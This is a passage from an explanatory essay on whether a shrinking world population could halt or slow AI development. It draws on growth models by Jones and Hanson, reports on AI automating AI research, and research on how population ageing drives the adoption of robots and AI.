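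But the recovery may not last. Marriages, which are a good guide to later births in South Korea, were 11.7 per cent lower in September 2026 than a year earlier. Part of that drop may be because the Chuseok holiday fell in September in 2026 but in October in 2025. Even if the recovery continues, fertility of 0.95 is less than half the replacement rate. The rise from 0.72 in 2023 to 0.9 lengthens the halving time only from about 19 years to 25.

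Timing can also make a recovery look larger than it is. Suppose women who would once have had their second child at 27 now wait until 34. The fertility rate falls while they wait and rises when they catch up, yet each still has two children. Demographers therefore also measure lifetime fertility, the average number of children that women born in a given year ever have. *Can fertility return to replacement levels?* (2026) quotes a finding by Geruso and Spears that lifetime fertility has fallen below 1.9 in 24 countries in a large international database and has never returned to 2.1 in any of them. The record covers only a few decades, so it can't rule out a recovery over centuries, but it gives little reason to expect one soon.

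Governments have not found a way to produce a lasting rise in fertility. *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* (Geruso and Spears, 2026) concludes that birth incentives can raise the annual rate considerably without much changing how many children women have in total. Even when Romania banned abortion and made modern contraception almost impossible to get, the annual rate rose only briefly and lifetime fertility did not change. Singapore has committed nearly S$7 billion to marriage and parenthood incentives in its 2026 financial year. Its fertility rate has fallen from 1.24 to 0.87 children per woman in a decade, though it might have fallen further without such help.

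Modest gains in fertility would still slow the decline. BioEdge's *What does the world's 'low-fertility' future look like?* (2026) describes projections in *The Lancet* in which birth policies reduce the number of countries with fertility below 1.3 from 94 to 30. If a country raised its fertility from 1.2 to 1.4, its population would halve in 51 years instead of 37, which is a worthwhile delay.

High-fertility minorities, such as some strict religious communities, could eventually reverse the decline by themselves. Suppose that 1 per cent of a population has four children per woman, everyone else has 1.4, and all the children stay in their parents' group. The population would shrink for roughly 120 years, to about a third of its original size, and then start growing again. But if half of the minority's children left and adopted the majority's habits, the minority would keep only two children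 per woman, too few for it to grow.

Spears and colleagues doubt that this will happen on a large scale. They cite research finding that the tendency of people from large families to have large families is too weak to raise overall fertility much. Fertility is also falling in almost every group that researchers have studied. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick are slightly more open to the possibility. Their conclusion, reproduced in Sawyer's *New Paper* (2026), says that changes in the make-up of the population could alter their forecast. They expect fertility to hold at about 1.8 children per woman in very religious societies, near 1.5 in northern Europe, around 1.2 in Latin America and near 1 in East Asia. They expect a small rebound from delayed births but not much more.

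Migration can keep one country's population up, but it doesn't add people to the world. The UN expects immigration to reduce population decline in 50 countries and areas, and emigration to deepen it in 14 that already have extremely low fertility. Spears and colleagues compared UN forecasts with and without migration and found that the world totals for 2100 differed by only 12 million people, or 0.12 per cent.

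If fertility returns to replacement, the size of the population afterwards will depend on when the recovery begins. Spears and colleagues modelled this, starting from an earlier UN forecast in which the population peaks in the 2080s. The population would settle at about 8 billion if the recovery began in 2125, but could settle at 2 to 4 billion if it began in 2175, after a period of very low fertility. In their main case, where fertility first falls to 1.66, a thirty-year delay in the recovery permanently reduces the population by about 19 per cent.

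## Would a shrinking population stop AI from being developed?

A long population decline could eventually bring new discoveries almost to a halt. But the world's population is still growing, a decline would take many decades to have most of its effect, and current forecasts put AGI well before then. Low birth rates could prevent AGI only if something else first delayed it for most of this century.

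The best support for the population claim comes from a model by the economist Charles Jones and a calculation by Hanson. Both estimate how much more progress a shrinking world could make, but not how much progress AGI needs, which matters just as much.

### Why knowledge would reach a ceiling

Any number of people can use the same idea. In the GovAI webinar *Ben Jones & Chad Jones on Economic Growth in the Long Run*, Chad Jones explains that a billion people can use a theorem of calculus without using it up, unlike an apple, which only one person can eat. One discovery can therefore raise everyone's income, and a larger population makes more discoveries.

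Jones turns this into an equation. Let *A* be the stock of ideas and *N* the population. The stock of ideas grows at the rate

*aNA*⁻ᵇ

Here *a* measures how good people are at finding ideas, and *b* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If *b* is 3, each doubling of the stock of ideas means that eight times as many people are needed to keep it growing at the same rate. Economists call this theory semi-endogenous growth. In it, new ideas raise living standards, and lasting growth needs a growing number of researchers. For simplicity, Jones treats everyone as a part-time researcher, so research shrinks as fast as the population does.

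Suppose the population shrinks at a steady rate *n*, from *N*₀ today to *N*₀e⁻ⁿᵗ after *t* years. The stock of ideas then changes each year by

d*A*/d*t* = *aN*₀e⁻ⁿᵗ*A*¹⁻ᵇ

Multiplying both sides by *A*ᵇ⁻¹ and integrating from today, when the stock is *A*₀, gives

(*A*ᵇ − *A*₀ᵇ)/*b* = (*aN*₀/*n*)(1 − e⁻ⁿᵗ)

Today's growth rate of ideas, *g*, equals *aN*₀*A*₀⁻ᵇ. Dividing the equation by *A*₀ᵇ and substituting *g* gives

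(*A*/*A*₀)ᵇ = 1 + (*bg*/*n*)(1 − e⁻ⁿᵗ)

As the years pass, e⁻ⁿᵗ shrinks towards zero, so the stock of ideas approaches a ceiling that it never passes:

*A*ₘₐₓ = *A*₀(1 + *bg*/*n*)^(1/*b*)

If ideas grow by 2 per cent a year today, the population shrinks by 1 per cent a year and *b* is 3, the ceiling on ideas is the cube root of 7, or about 1.9 times today's level. Income per person rises in proportion to ideas in this version of the model, so it would level off at the same multiple. Average income would not fall, but total output would fall towards zero as the population shrank. If ideas kept growing at today's rate, income per person would reach that level in only 32 years.

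Jones sets both growth and population decline at 1 per cent and finds that incomes would level off 60 to 90 per cent above today's. The table compares his cases with the example above. "Duplicated work" means that researchers sometimes make the same discovery twice, so twice as many researchers produce less than twice the results.

| Case | Ceiling, compared with today | Years to reach it at today's growth rate | Years for a shrinking world to get halfway |
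|---|---|---|---|
| **Example above** | 1.9 times | 32 | 43 |
| **Jones, *b* = 3** | 1.6 times | 46 | 49 |
| **Jones, *b* = 2, with duplicated work** | 1.9 times | 65 | 73 |
| **Jones, ideas get no harder to find** | 2.7 times | 100 | 97 |

The last column comes from Jones's formulas. His article gives longer times, 85 to 133 years for the two middle cases, but those match a population shrinking by 0.5 per cent a year, not 1 per cent.

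The ceiling exists because the population keeps shrinking, not because it is small. If the population in the example above stayed constant, ideas would reach 1.9 times today's level after 100 years and keep growing, though more and more slowly.

Jones argues that a shrinking population would not keep getting more productive by inheriting machines and buildings, because equipment wears out at 3 to 5 per cent a year or more, while populations shrink by perhaps 1 per cent. People would have to keep replacing their machines, so the number of machines per person would not keep rising.

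### How much innovation would be left

Hanson reaches a similar result with a simpler method in *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*. He assumes the rate of innovation is proportional to the size of the world economy, and that the economy grows steadily until some date and then shrinks steadily forever, at the same rate as the population.

He then asks how long a growing economy would take to produce as much as the shrinking one ever will. Let *D* be the time in which the growing economy doubles and *H* the time in which the shrinking one halves. If both start at size 1, the shrinking economy's total output over all future years is *H*/ln 2. In *T* years, the growing economy produces *D*(2^(*T*/*D*) − 1)/ln 2. Setting the two equal gives

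*T* = *D* log₂(1 + *H*/*D*)

The total innovation left, measured in years of progress at the usual rate, is *T* plus the number of years before the decline begins. Hanson sets *D* at 23.9 years, about how long the world economy has taken to double since 1980. He expects the decline to start in about 30 years, which matches the 2056 population peak in *Terra Incognita*. In the UN's central forecast, the peak is about 58 years away.

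| Fertility rate | Halving time | Innovation left if decline starts in 30 years | Innovation left if decline starts in 58 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1.05** | 30 years | 58 years' worth | 86 years' worth |
| **1.48** | 60 years | 73 years' worth | 101 years' worth |
| **1.68** | 93 years | 85 years' worth | 113 years' worth |
| **1.77** | 120 years | 92 years' worth | 120 years' worth |

Hanson gives results for halving times of 30, 60 and 120 years, with the decline starting in 30 years. He pairs the 120-year halving time with a fertility rate of 1.68, which is correct only if replacement fertility is 2.0. His other two pairs assume 2.1. Using 2.1 here too shortens the halving time to about 93 years and lowers his most hopeful estimate from 92 years' worth to 85. The date of the population peak matters more than this correction, because using the UN's date adds 28 years' worth to every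 row.

These estimates are rough. Hanson expects his formula to overstate innovation somewhat, because a real economy would slow down before it started to shrink. He also notes that young people innovate more and that there will be fewer of them. One of his readers countered that better institutions could produce more innovation than today's do, even with a tenth of the population. This is possible, but Hanson points out that firms and governments have long tried to promote innovation locally without much success.

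Once the population begins to decline, Hanson's method gives 28 to 62 more years' worth of innovation, and Jones's model gives 32 to 65 in the cases where ideas get harder to find. Both methods assume that research shrinks along with the population, so their agreement adds less support than it would if their assumptions differed.

### Would AGI lie beyond the ceiling?

Even a permanent limit on knowledge would prevent AGI only if building AGI required knowledge beyond that limit. Hanson doubts that human-level AI will come in time, but he doesn't estimate how many years' worth of innovation such AI would take.

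Most forecasts put AGI far sooner than his horizon. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) report in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that in February 2025 the median Metaculus forecast for the first general AI was mid-2030. They think AI will probably match the combined effort of all human researchers within two decades. *Import AI 407* (Clark, 2025) ran the headline "DeepMind sees AGI by 2030".

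These dates may be too early. AI developers benefit when people expect AGI soon. The Metaculus forecast is for when an AI will pass a set of tests, including a two-hour conversation with judges who try to identify it as an AI, and an AI might pass them without being able to do most paid work. But the dates would have to be far too early for population decline to stop AI from being developed. AGI in 2045 would take about 19 more years of progress, and even Hanson's least hopeful case leaves 58.

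Progress in AI also depends less on the size of the world economy than innovation in general does. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010, while the world economy has grown about 3 per cent a year. Investors made this possible by spending a rapidly growing share of the world's income on AI.

That share can't rise forever. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the largest runs could grow by another factor of about 10,000 before they hit limits such as electricity supply, probably well within a decade. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, further growth in computing power will depend more on better chips and a larger economy. Hanson's assumption would then fit AI much better than today.

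### Fewer people, more researchers

The number of researchers doesn't have to fall with the population, because very few people do research. MacAskill and Moorhouse put the world total at roughly 10 million, or about one person in 800. Only some of them work on AI, so that field could keep growing by attracting people from other fields even if the total number of researchers shrank.

If the population fell by 1 per cent a year, the world could keep 10 million researchers for 69 years by raising their share from one in 800 to one in 400. Keeping progress steady would be harder, because new ideas take more and more research effort to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite an estimate that the effective number of researchers has grown about twentyfold since 1930 while technological progress has stayed roughly constant. Research effort now grows by up to 4 per cent a year. For it to keep growing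 at that rate while the population shrank by 1 per cent a year, one person in 20 would have to be a researcher after about 75 years. That might be achievable, but the share couldn't keep rising at that rate for another 75 years. Raising the share of researchers can therefore postpone Jones's ceiling for decades but not remove it.

More countries could also take part in research. Jones notes that ideas spread across borders, so the relevant population is the total across all countries that produce them. The populations of China, Japan and much of Europe are already shrinking, but India and several African countries could supply many more researchers than they do now.

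Better education might also make up for smaller numbers. Marois and Lutz argue in *Low fertility may persist and could be good for the economy* (2026) that more education, higher employment and rising productivity can offset or even outweigh low birth rates. According to IIASA, their research institute, they think parents and governments can invest more in each child when there are fewer children. Their paper is about the whole economy, but the same reasoning applies to research, since a better-educated generation can supply more scientists.

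Jones doubts that education could make up for a shrinking population forever. If every generation spends 16 years in school, each may reach a high standard, but it won't keep exceeding the one before. To keep offsetting the decline, each generation would have to learn more from the same number of school years than its parents did, and Jones knows of no evidence for this. He and Marois and Lutz may all be right, because they describe different periods. Education could plausibly offset low fertility for several decades, which is the period that matters most for AGI.

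### How much AI research AI already does

AI may also replace some of the missing researchers before it reaches human level. The best recent figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report on how its researchers use coding agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main results.

| Research task at OpenAI | Share that agents completed without human help, March 2026 | October 2026 |
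|---|---|---|
| **Would take a person 2 to 4 hours** | 23% | 46% |
| **Would take a person 4 to 8 hours** | 13% | 35% |

The agents' success rate also depended heavily on the task. OpenAI estimated it at 79 per cent for monitoring training runs and 25 per cent for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

This is fast improvement for seven months, but the figures cover only tasks that researchers chose to give to agents, so they don't mean that AI does 46 per cent of OpenAI's research. OpenAI also estimated both the length of the tasks and the success rates. People still decide what to study and judge the results. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, quotes the company's view that humans are "still central to AI development" and reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day, so this help can be expensive.

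Other measures of AI's contribution are easy to misread. In September, OpenAI reported 3.1 days of agent work for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this figure adds up the agents' running time, even when several run at once, and doesn't measure how much useful research they do.

A month before OpenAI published its figures, Google DeepMind found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", although AI is automating some parts of the work (Google, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026). Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that AI wrote most of Google's production code, but that a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes.

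OpenAI's and Google's findings are compatible. If agents finish half of the short tasks but researchers still have to wait for experiments and decide what to try next, the whole project may take almost as long as before. Google's report is harder to reconcile with what its AI chief said a few weeks later. According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026), the company now attributes Gemini's recent advances to AI that helps build its successors, and agents already control some of the computing power used to develop new models. The October report is better evidence because it was a formal assessment, but it may already be out of date.

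METR (2026) finds the claims of acceleration credible but says the size of the effect is hard to determine. Many benchmarks compare AI with what people achieve in 8 or 40 hours, or have no human comparison, and their problems are often simpler than those at a leading laboratory. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a July 2025 workshop, describes disagreement among experts about what comes next. Some think AI research is heading for full automation, while others see AI as just another software tool.

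This disagreement matters a great deal for how soon AGI will arrive, but much less for whether a shrinking population would stop AI from being developed. To offset a population decline of 1 per cent a year, AI would have to make research only about 1 per cent more productive each year, a gain so small that Google could easily fail to notice it.

### Adding machines to the equation

In his model, Jones assumes that only people can produce ideas. He accepts that AI could overturn his result by keeping living standards growing even as the population declines. He presents the ceiling as a possibility that deserves attention, not as a forecast.

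To see how AI could change the result, let *N* in his equation stand for all research effort, human and artificial. Suppose AI research is worth 1 per cent of human research today and grows by 5 per cent a year, while human research shrinks by 1 per cent a year. The total would fall by a little over a quarter over 50 years, then return to today's level after about 80 years and keep rising. There would be no ceiling as long as AI research kept growing. AI could therefore extend Hanson's deadline long before it reached human level.

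AI research effort is probably growing much faster than that. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that each year companies can run about 25 times as many AI systems of a given ability as the year before, because models become roughly ten times more efficient and the computing power for running them grows 2.5-fold. But if the systems can't do a researcher's job, running more of them won't replace many researchers.

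Ben Jones, the other speaker at the GovAI webinar, emphasises this limit. He thinks growth may depend less on what we do well than on "what is essential, yet hard to improve". For example, computers have become enormously faster over several decades, but economic growth has not sped up, because other things held it back. If some research tasks always need a person, the number of people will still limit progress.

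Partial automation could still delay Jones's ceiling for a long time. Suppose AI took over half of all research work at little cost, and nobody ever automated the other half. Researchers could concentrate on the half that still needed them and do twice as much of it, so total research would double. At a decline of 1 per cent a year, the population would take 69 years to halve and cancel this gain. The ceiling would then return at a higher level.

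If AI could do every research task, a shrinking population would no longer limit progress. The economist Philip Trammell said that such AI could raise the growth rate even if ideas kept getting harder to find. He thought it probably wouldn't make growth explode, because ideas seem to get harder to find too quickly.

MacAskill and Moorhouse are more optimistic. Using nearly the same equation as Jones, they calculate that the world would make a century's worth of progress in a decade if total research effort grew about 600-fold over that time. In their conservative scenario, once AI matches human researchers, AI research effort grows ten-million-fold in ten years. They acknowledge that experiments, laboratory equipment and trials on people would slow progress, but expect AI to design better experiments and replace some with simulations. Their scenario may well be too optimistic, but AI could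 fall far short of it and still make up for a declining population.

Rachael Ngai, another economist at the webinar, expected the world's population to stop growing in about 80 years and doubted that AI could replace human researchers by then. One of her reasons was that, in data up to 2019, AI could identify people drinking coffee in videos less than 10 per cent of the time and had barely improved in a decade. Whether AI will be ready in time is still a good question, but her evidence is badly out of date, because AI now completes research tasks that would take a person several hours.

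### When the argument would revive

The population claim would become much stronger if AI stalled for a long time. In *Fertility and the AI event horizon*, the economist Sumner considers three possible futures: AI progress slows dramatically, AI provides billions of robots with human-level intelligence, or someone builds superintelligence. He thinks that once AI dominates the economy, nobody can predict birth rates. People might have even fewer children because they have so much else to enjoy, or have large families because they no longer have to work.

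If he is right, population forecasts for the next few centuries are reliable only if AI slows down. Using those forecasts as evidence that AGI will never arrive would be circular, because they already assume that nothing like AGI changes how people live.

If AI progress stalled for ten or twenty years, population decline would still make little difference. Even with fertility of 1.5 children per woman, the world would have about as many people in 2140 as it did in the 1980s. Researchers made plenty of progress then, although ideas are harder to find now. Population decline would probably become the main obstacle only if AI stalled well into the next century and existing AI tools did little to make up for the missing researchers.

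Over several centuries, the decline could be drastic. Geruso and Spears calculate in *With a Whimper* that if world fertility settled at 1.66 children per woman, births would fall from about 140 million a year in 2022 to 20 million by 2350. They are unsure whether a population that small could sustain a complex modern economy. This is a serious concern for AI, which depends on a few extremely expensive chip factories. If the market became too small to pay for new ones, AI developers could lose computing power even if they still had enough researchers.

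A small population could also forget what it once knew. Jones cites evidence that the people of Tasmania lost technologies over thousands of years. He thinks modern methods of storing knowledge may prevent this. If knowledge decayed at a steady rate, though, living standards in his model would fall instead of levelling off.

A ban on AGI could have the same effect as a technical stall, but it would have to last for generations. Recent calls to slow AI are much more modest. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants companies to slow down voluntarily and governments to impose safety rules.

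The effect of a lasting ban would also depend on what it covered. If it stopped companies from training more powerful models but let scientists keep using existing ones, AI could still offset some of the decline in researchers. If it also kept AI out of research, the world would lose that help as the number of young scientists fell.

Hanson expects innovation to resume once fertility rises again, but Jones gives a reason why it might not. Parents don't take into account that their child's discoveries could benefit everyone, so they may have fewer children than would be best for society. A government could try to correct this by encouraging larger families. But as the population shrinks, knowledge per person grows, so each extra child adds proportionally less to what people already know, while raising a child takes as much of the parents' time as before. If the government waits too long, even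 a policy designed to maximise people's welfare could let the population keep shrinking.

This trap depends on people being the only source of ideas. If AI could also make discoveries, a small population might return to growth without having more children. It might even start with models its ancestors had saved, if it could still make the chips to run them.

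## Would a shortage of workers slow or speed the use of AI?

Employers in ageing countries will run short of workers long before the world runs short of inventors. In factories, such shortages have sped up automation. They may also speed up the use of AI in offices, but the evidence for this is much weaker, and some features of older societies slow the adoption of new technology.

### Why ageing countries buy more robots

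The economists Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021) note in *Demographics and Automation* that people under about 55 do most of the manual work in factories, while older people more often work in offices and services. So as a population ages, manual workers become scarce and their wages rise.

In the model, a firm gives a task to a machine when *W*/*A* is greater than *P*, where *W* is the worker's wage, *A* is how much a worker gets done compared with a machine, and *P* is the cost of the machine. Suppose a welder earns $30 an hour and finishes two frames an hour, so each frame costs $15 in wages. A robot that welds frames for $16 each isn't worth buying. If a shortage pushes the wage up to $34, each frame costs $17 and the robot is cheaper. Higher wages also make it more profitable to invent such machines, so companies in ageing countries develop more of them and export them.

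Acemoglu and Restrepo compared ageing with the use of industrial robots from 1993 to 2014 in 60 countries. They measured ageing as the change in the ratio of people aged 56 and over to people aged 21 to 55 between 1990 and 2025, using a forecast for 2025 because firms expect to keep a robot for about twelve years. In the half of the countries that were ageing faster, the average rose from 0.87 to 5.05 robots per thousand industrial workers. In the other half, it rose from 0.40 to 1.90.

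A rise of 10 percentage points in the ageing ratio was associated with about 1.6 more robots per thousand workers. In the main estimate, ageing accounts for half of the gap in robot adoption between Germany and the United States. MIT News reports 80 per cent, a figure from a calculation that gives more weight to countries with large manufacturing sectors.

There is strong evidence that ageing caused some of the automation. Robots could instead have caused ageing, for example if young people left countries where machines had taken the factory jobs. To check for this, Acemoglu and Restrepo predicted each country's ageing from its birth rates between 1950 and 1984, which can't have been a response to robots that firms bought decades later. The estimated effect of ageing was slightly larger with this method. Comparing different periods within the same country gave similar results, so lasting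 national differences are unlikely to explain the link. Ageing countries also didn't import more computers or laundry machines, as they might have if they were buying more equipment of every kind.

The evidence from within the United States is weaker. Acemoglu and Restrepo had no count of robots for the country's 722 local labour markets, so they checked which areas had companies that install and maintain robots. A simple comparison shows little link between ageing and the presence of these companies. When they predicted ageing from past birth rates, a 10-point rise in the ratio increased the chance that an area had such a company by about 6 percentage points, compared with an average chance of 20 per cent. The simple comparison is unreliable because Americans often move between areas for work, but without it the local result depends heavily on the birth-rate method.

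Summaries of this research disagree about how much of the difference between countries is explained by ageing, because the figure changed between versions of *Demographics and Automation*. Acemoglu and Restrepo released drafts of the paper in March and November 2018.

| Version | Ages in the ratio | Share of the variation in robot adoption that ageing explains |
|---|---|---|
| **March 2018 draft** | 56 and over to 26–55 | Close to 40% |
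| **November 2018 draft, 52 countries** | 56 and over to 21–55 | 40% to 65% |
| **Published version, 60 countries** | 56 and over to 21–55 | 35% |

Ageing explains 35 per cent of the variation between countries in robot adoption. The published introduction also mentions "close to a half", but that phrase covers other automation technologies too. In the detailed results, ageing explains about half of the variation only for exports of robots, and about a fifth for imports.

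These results depend on the population's mix of ages, not its size. Once Acemoglu and Restrepo accounted for ageing, changes in total population had no further effect on robot adoption. If fertility stayed low for a century, the mix of ages would eventually settle while the population kept shrinking. The extra pressure to automate might then fade, although firms would probably keep replacing their existing robots.

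### Would offices follow?

AI now does mostly office work, and the research on robots gives little reason to expect ageing to speed its use in offices. Ageing countries did not import more computers or patent more software. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, ageing makes manual workers scarce but office and service workers relatively plentiful, so it could even weaken the case for automating offices. They note that little research covers automation outside production work.

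On the other hand, AI may compete mainly with younger office workers. André and Schief studied adult skills surveys for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and found that exposure to automation by AI declines rapidly with age. Young office workers haven't become scarce in the United States, where young people in exposed occupations have found it harder to get hired. If they did become scarce, a firm that couldn't hire junior accountants would have the same reason to try AI as a factory without welders has to try robots.

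Some employers use AI to cope with shortages. At the end of 2024, the OECD surveyed more than 5,000 small and medium-sized firms in seven countries. According to its report, *Generative AI and the SME Workforce*, 31 per cent used generative AI, which produces text, images or computer code, and firms reported that it helped compensate for labour shortages. This is evidence that AI is useful to firms that lack staff, but not that those firms adopt it sooner than others.

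### Cheaper money for AI

Ageing might also speed up AI by making investment cheaper. People who expect a long retirement save more, and investors can put those savings into data centres and software.

Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, models an economy made up of workers and retirees. Workers decide how much to save and how many children to have, and each child takes up about a fifth of their time. Firms produce output from ordinary capital *K*, hours of work *H* and AI capital *M*:

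*Y* = *K*ᵅ[*H*ᵖ + (*φM*)ᵖ]^((1 − α)/*p*)

Here *φ* is the productivity of AI and α, set at 0.33, is the share of ordinary capital in production. The number *p*, set at 0.5, reflects how easily firms can replace labour with AI. Yango then calculates the effects of a small improvement in AI and of a small rise in the chance of surviving into retirement.

| | AI becomes more productive | People live longer |
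|---|---|---|
| **Output** | +0.11% at first | +0.3% at its peak |
| **Real wage** | +0.027% | +0.14% |
| **Real interest rate** | +0.08% | −0.2% |
| **Return on AI capital** | +0.43% | −0.11% |
| **Fertility** | Very slightly higher | −0.2% |

In both cases firms end up with more AI capital. Longer lives increase it because savers have more to invest, even though each investment earns less.

The direction of this effect is plausible, but we can infer little from its size about a country with a shrinking workforce. Yango studies longer lives, not falling birth rates. It assumes two children per household, and its equations replace each working household with two more, so the workforce doubles every generation.

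A further assumption, which matters more for AGI, is how easily AI can replace labour. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, which Yango sets at 2. At that level, 10 per cent more AI capital raises output by 1.38 per cent and wages by 0.35 per cent, while workers' share of income falls by about 1 per cent. If the elasticity is above roughly 3, more AI lowers wages. Yango considers this unlikely because most estimates for labour and capital in general are below 1, and even the high ones are only about 1.3. But those estimates describe machines that could do only part of people's work. AGI could do most of it, so the elasticity may be high enough for more AI to lower wages.

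### Japan and South Korea

If worker shortages alone drove the use of AI, Japan and South Korea should be far ahead. Japan's working-age population has fallen from about 87 million in the mid-1990s to about 74 million. In 2014, South Korea had 19.7 industrial robots per thousand industrial workers, Japan had 13.8 and the United States had 8.4. Of the countries in Acemoglu and Restrepo's main comparison, South Korea was ageing fastest and adopting the most robots. They left Japan out because the definition used in its official robot count had changed.

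South Korea still led in 2023, when the International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, counted 1,012 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers there, compared with 419 in Japan and 295 in the United States.

Both governments are also promoting AI. Japan's AI law of 2025 encourages research and use, and sets no penalties for companies. South Korea budgeted about 10 trillion won for AI in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. The Bank of Korea estimated in 2025 that ageing and a smaller workforce would reduce the country's output by 16.5 per cent by 2050, and that AI could limit the loss to 5.9 per cent. This projection depends on how widely firms adopt AI.

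People in Japan and South Korea have taken up AI at very different rates. Japan's communications ministry reported that about 27 per cent of people there had used generative AI by the 2024 financial year, compared with 69 per cent in the United States. In a 2025 Bank of Korea survey, about 64 per cent of South Korean workers had used it. The surveys covered different groups, and use has probably grown since, but the gap suggests that a labour shortage isn't enough to make people use AI.

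Care work is even harder to automate because much of it is physical. Japan's health ministry expects the country to need about 570,000 more care workers in 2040 than it had in 2022. The government has funded care robots for years, but James Wright reported in MIT Technology Review (*Inside Japan's long experiment in automating elder care*, 2023) that only about a tenth of care institutions in a large 2019 survey had introduced one.

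Robots helped some Japanese nursing homes manage a shortage of workers without replacing their staff. *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka, 2021) used regional differences in subsidies to estimate the robots' effect. Homes that adopted them employed more care workers and nurses on flexible contracts, and had less difficulty keeping staff.

### What slows adoption in older countries

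Older people use AI less. ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, reports OECD figures showing that 36.8 per cent of people had used generative AI in 2025, but only 14 per cent of those aged 55 to 75 had. If that age group made up 30 per cent of the people covered, about 47 per cent of everyone else used it. Moving a tenth of the population from the younger group to the older one would then lower overall use by only about three percentage points. The actual drop may be smaller, because many of today's users will keep using AI as they age.

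Employers can also reduce the difference in AI use between older and younger workers. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), a study of European workplaces, cites research showing that older workers consistently use generative AI less. It also cites evidence that use rises substantially when employers provide the tools and encourage staff to try them. Pizzinelli and Mendes Tavares (2025), in *AI and the Future of Work in an Aging Economy*, suggest that AI may encourage more people to work at older ages. That would ease the shortage of workers and some of the pressure to automate.

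The chief executive's age may matter more. According to *AI Investment and Firm Productivity* (2025), 47 per cent of Japanese firms with a chief executive under 45 had adopted AI, compared with 12 per cent of firms with a chief executive over 65. Age may not be the whole cause, since younger executives may be more likely to run technology companies or new firms.

Older societies also start fewer firms. In *Demographics and Entrepreneurship*, Liang, Wang and Lazear (2018) found that countries with a median age one standard deviation lower had a business formation rate 2.5 percentage points higher, or about 40 per cent of the average rate. In *Demographic Origins of the Startup Deficit*, Karahan, Pugsley and Şahin attribute more than half of the long decline in America's start-up rate to slower growth in its labour supply. Neither study measures AI use, but a new firm can organise its work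 around AI from the start, without having to change existing jobs and habits as an older firm would.

Smaller markets could discourage invention too. Acemoglu and Restrepo cite research showing that drug companies develop more medicines for age groups that are growing. This effect should be weaker for general AI models, which companies sell worldwide, than for products made for one country, such as software for Japanese care homes.

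Governments of ageing countries will have to spend more on pensions and care, which could leave less for AI programmes. There is no good estimate of how much this slows adoption, and South Korea's 2026 budget shows that an ageing country can still increase its AI spending rapidly. Tight budgets may limit support for displaced workers more than they limit AI programmes, and a government that can't afford generous support may face stronger demands to restrict the technology.

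The most direct obstacle is a shortage of people to build data centres. Construction and utilities rely heavily on workers under 56, so ageing makes electricians, builders and welders scarce. Associated Builders and Contractors, an American trade group, estimated that the construction industry needed 439,000 additional workers in 2025, though that figure covers all construction and doesn't measure delays to data centres. AI can't relieve this shortage, because most of the work is physical. High pay at data centres may attract builders from other projects, and the shortage could then slow housebuilding more than AI.

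### Do people resist less when machines fill vacancies?

Workers have less to fear from machines that fill vacancies than from machines that replace them. Insurance Journal's *Robots in an Aging Population* (2021) explains that robots have more often made up for missing workers in Germany and more often displaced workers in the United States. Acemoglu suggests that this difference could explain why Germany, Japan and South Korea have had better labour-market outcomes than the United States. His evidence is about jobs, not workers' opinions of robots. But in 1830, English farm workers were less likely to riot over threshing machines where they could find other work, and a labour shortage also makes other work easier to find.

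A shortage of workers doesn't end all opposition. In January 2026 the union at Hyundai Motor, South Korea's largest carmaker, said the company could not bring any humanoid robots into its plants without the union's agreement. Even in a country short of workers, people who lose a well-paid factory job might find only worse ones elsewhere.

Many governments will find automation easier to defend than immigration, the main alternative. The Migration Policy Institute calculates that for rich countries to keep the ratio of workers to retirees steady through migration alone, their combined population would have to grow by 75 per cent by 2050, which it considers politically unrealistic. Voters who want neither more immigrants nor longer waits for care have a reason to accept automation.

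What older voters want is less clear. Retired people may welcome AI because they have no job to lose and depend on nurses and carers, who are becoming scarce. But they also use AI least, and people who don't use AI are more pessimistic about it. In the ABC poll, the youngest Americans were the most critical of AI. This is evidence against the idea that an older electorate will be more hostile, but the poll covers only one country in one year, and today's young critics may keep their views as they age.

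Automation developed in ageing countries may also cause conflict in younger ones. More than 80 per cent of the robots that firms installed worldwide in 2017 came from Germany and Japan. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, when ageing leads a country to develop robots, they never lower wages there, but they can lower wages and employment in younger countries that adopt them later. If AI spreads in the same way, opposition could be strongest in countries such as India, which have many young workers and less influence over how AI develops.

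### Could AI change birth rates?

AI could also affect the number of future workers by changing how many children people have. In Yango's model, better AI raises wages, and slightly richer households have slightly more children. The effect fades as AI becomes a closer substitute for labour, because wages no longer rise. It might therefore disappear as AI approaches AGI.

People have used generative AI widely for only about four years, which is too short a time to measure its effect on family size. Industrial robots offer a rough comparison. In *Robots, Marriageable Men, Family, and Fertility*, Anelli, Giuntella and Stella found that American regions with more robots had fewer births within marriage and more outside it, with no change in overall fertility. In *Industrial Robots and Regional Fertility in European Countries*, Matysiak, Bellani and Bogusz found that robots tended to reduce fertility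 in industrial regions with less educated populations, but that fertility could rise in better-educated and more prosperous regions.

These results suggest that AI's effect on births will depend on who gains from it and who loses. Even if AI did raise the number of births, a child born in 2027 would not start work until the 2040s, too late to relieve the shortages employers face now.
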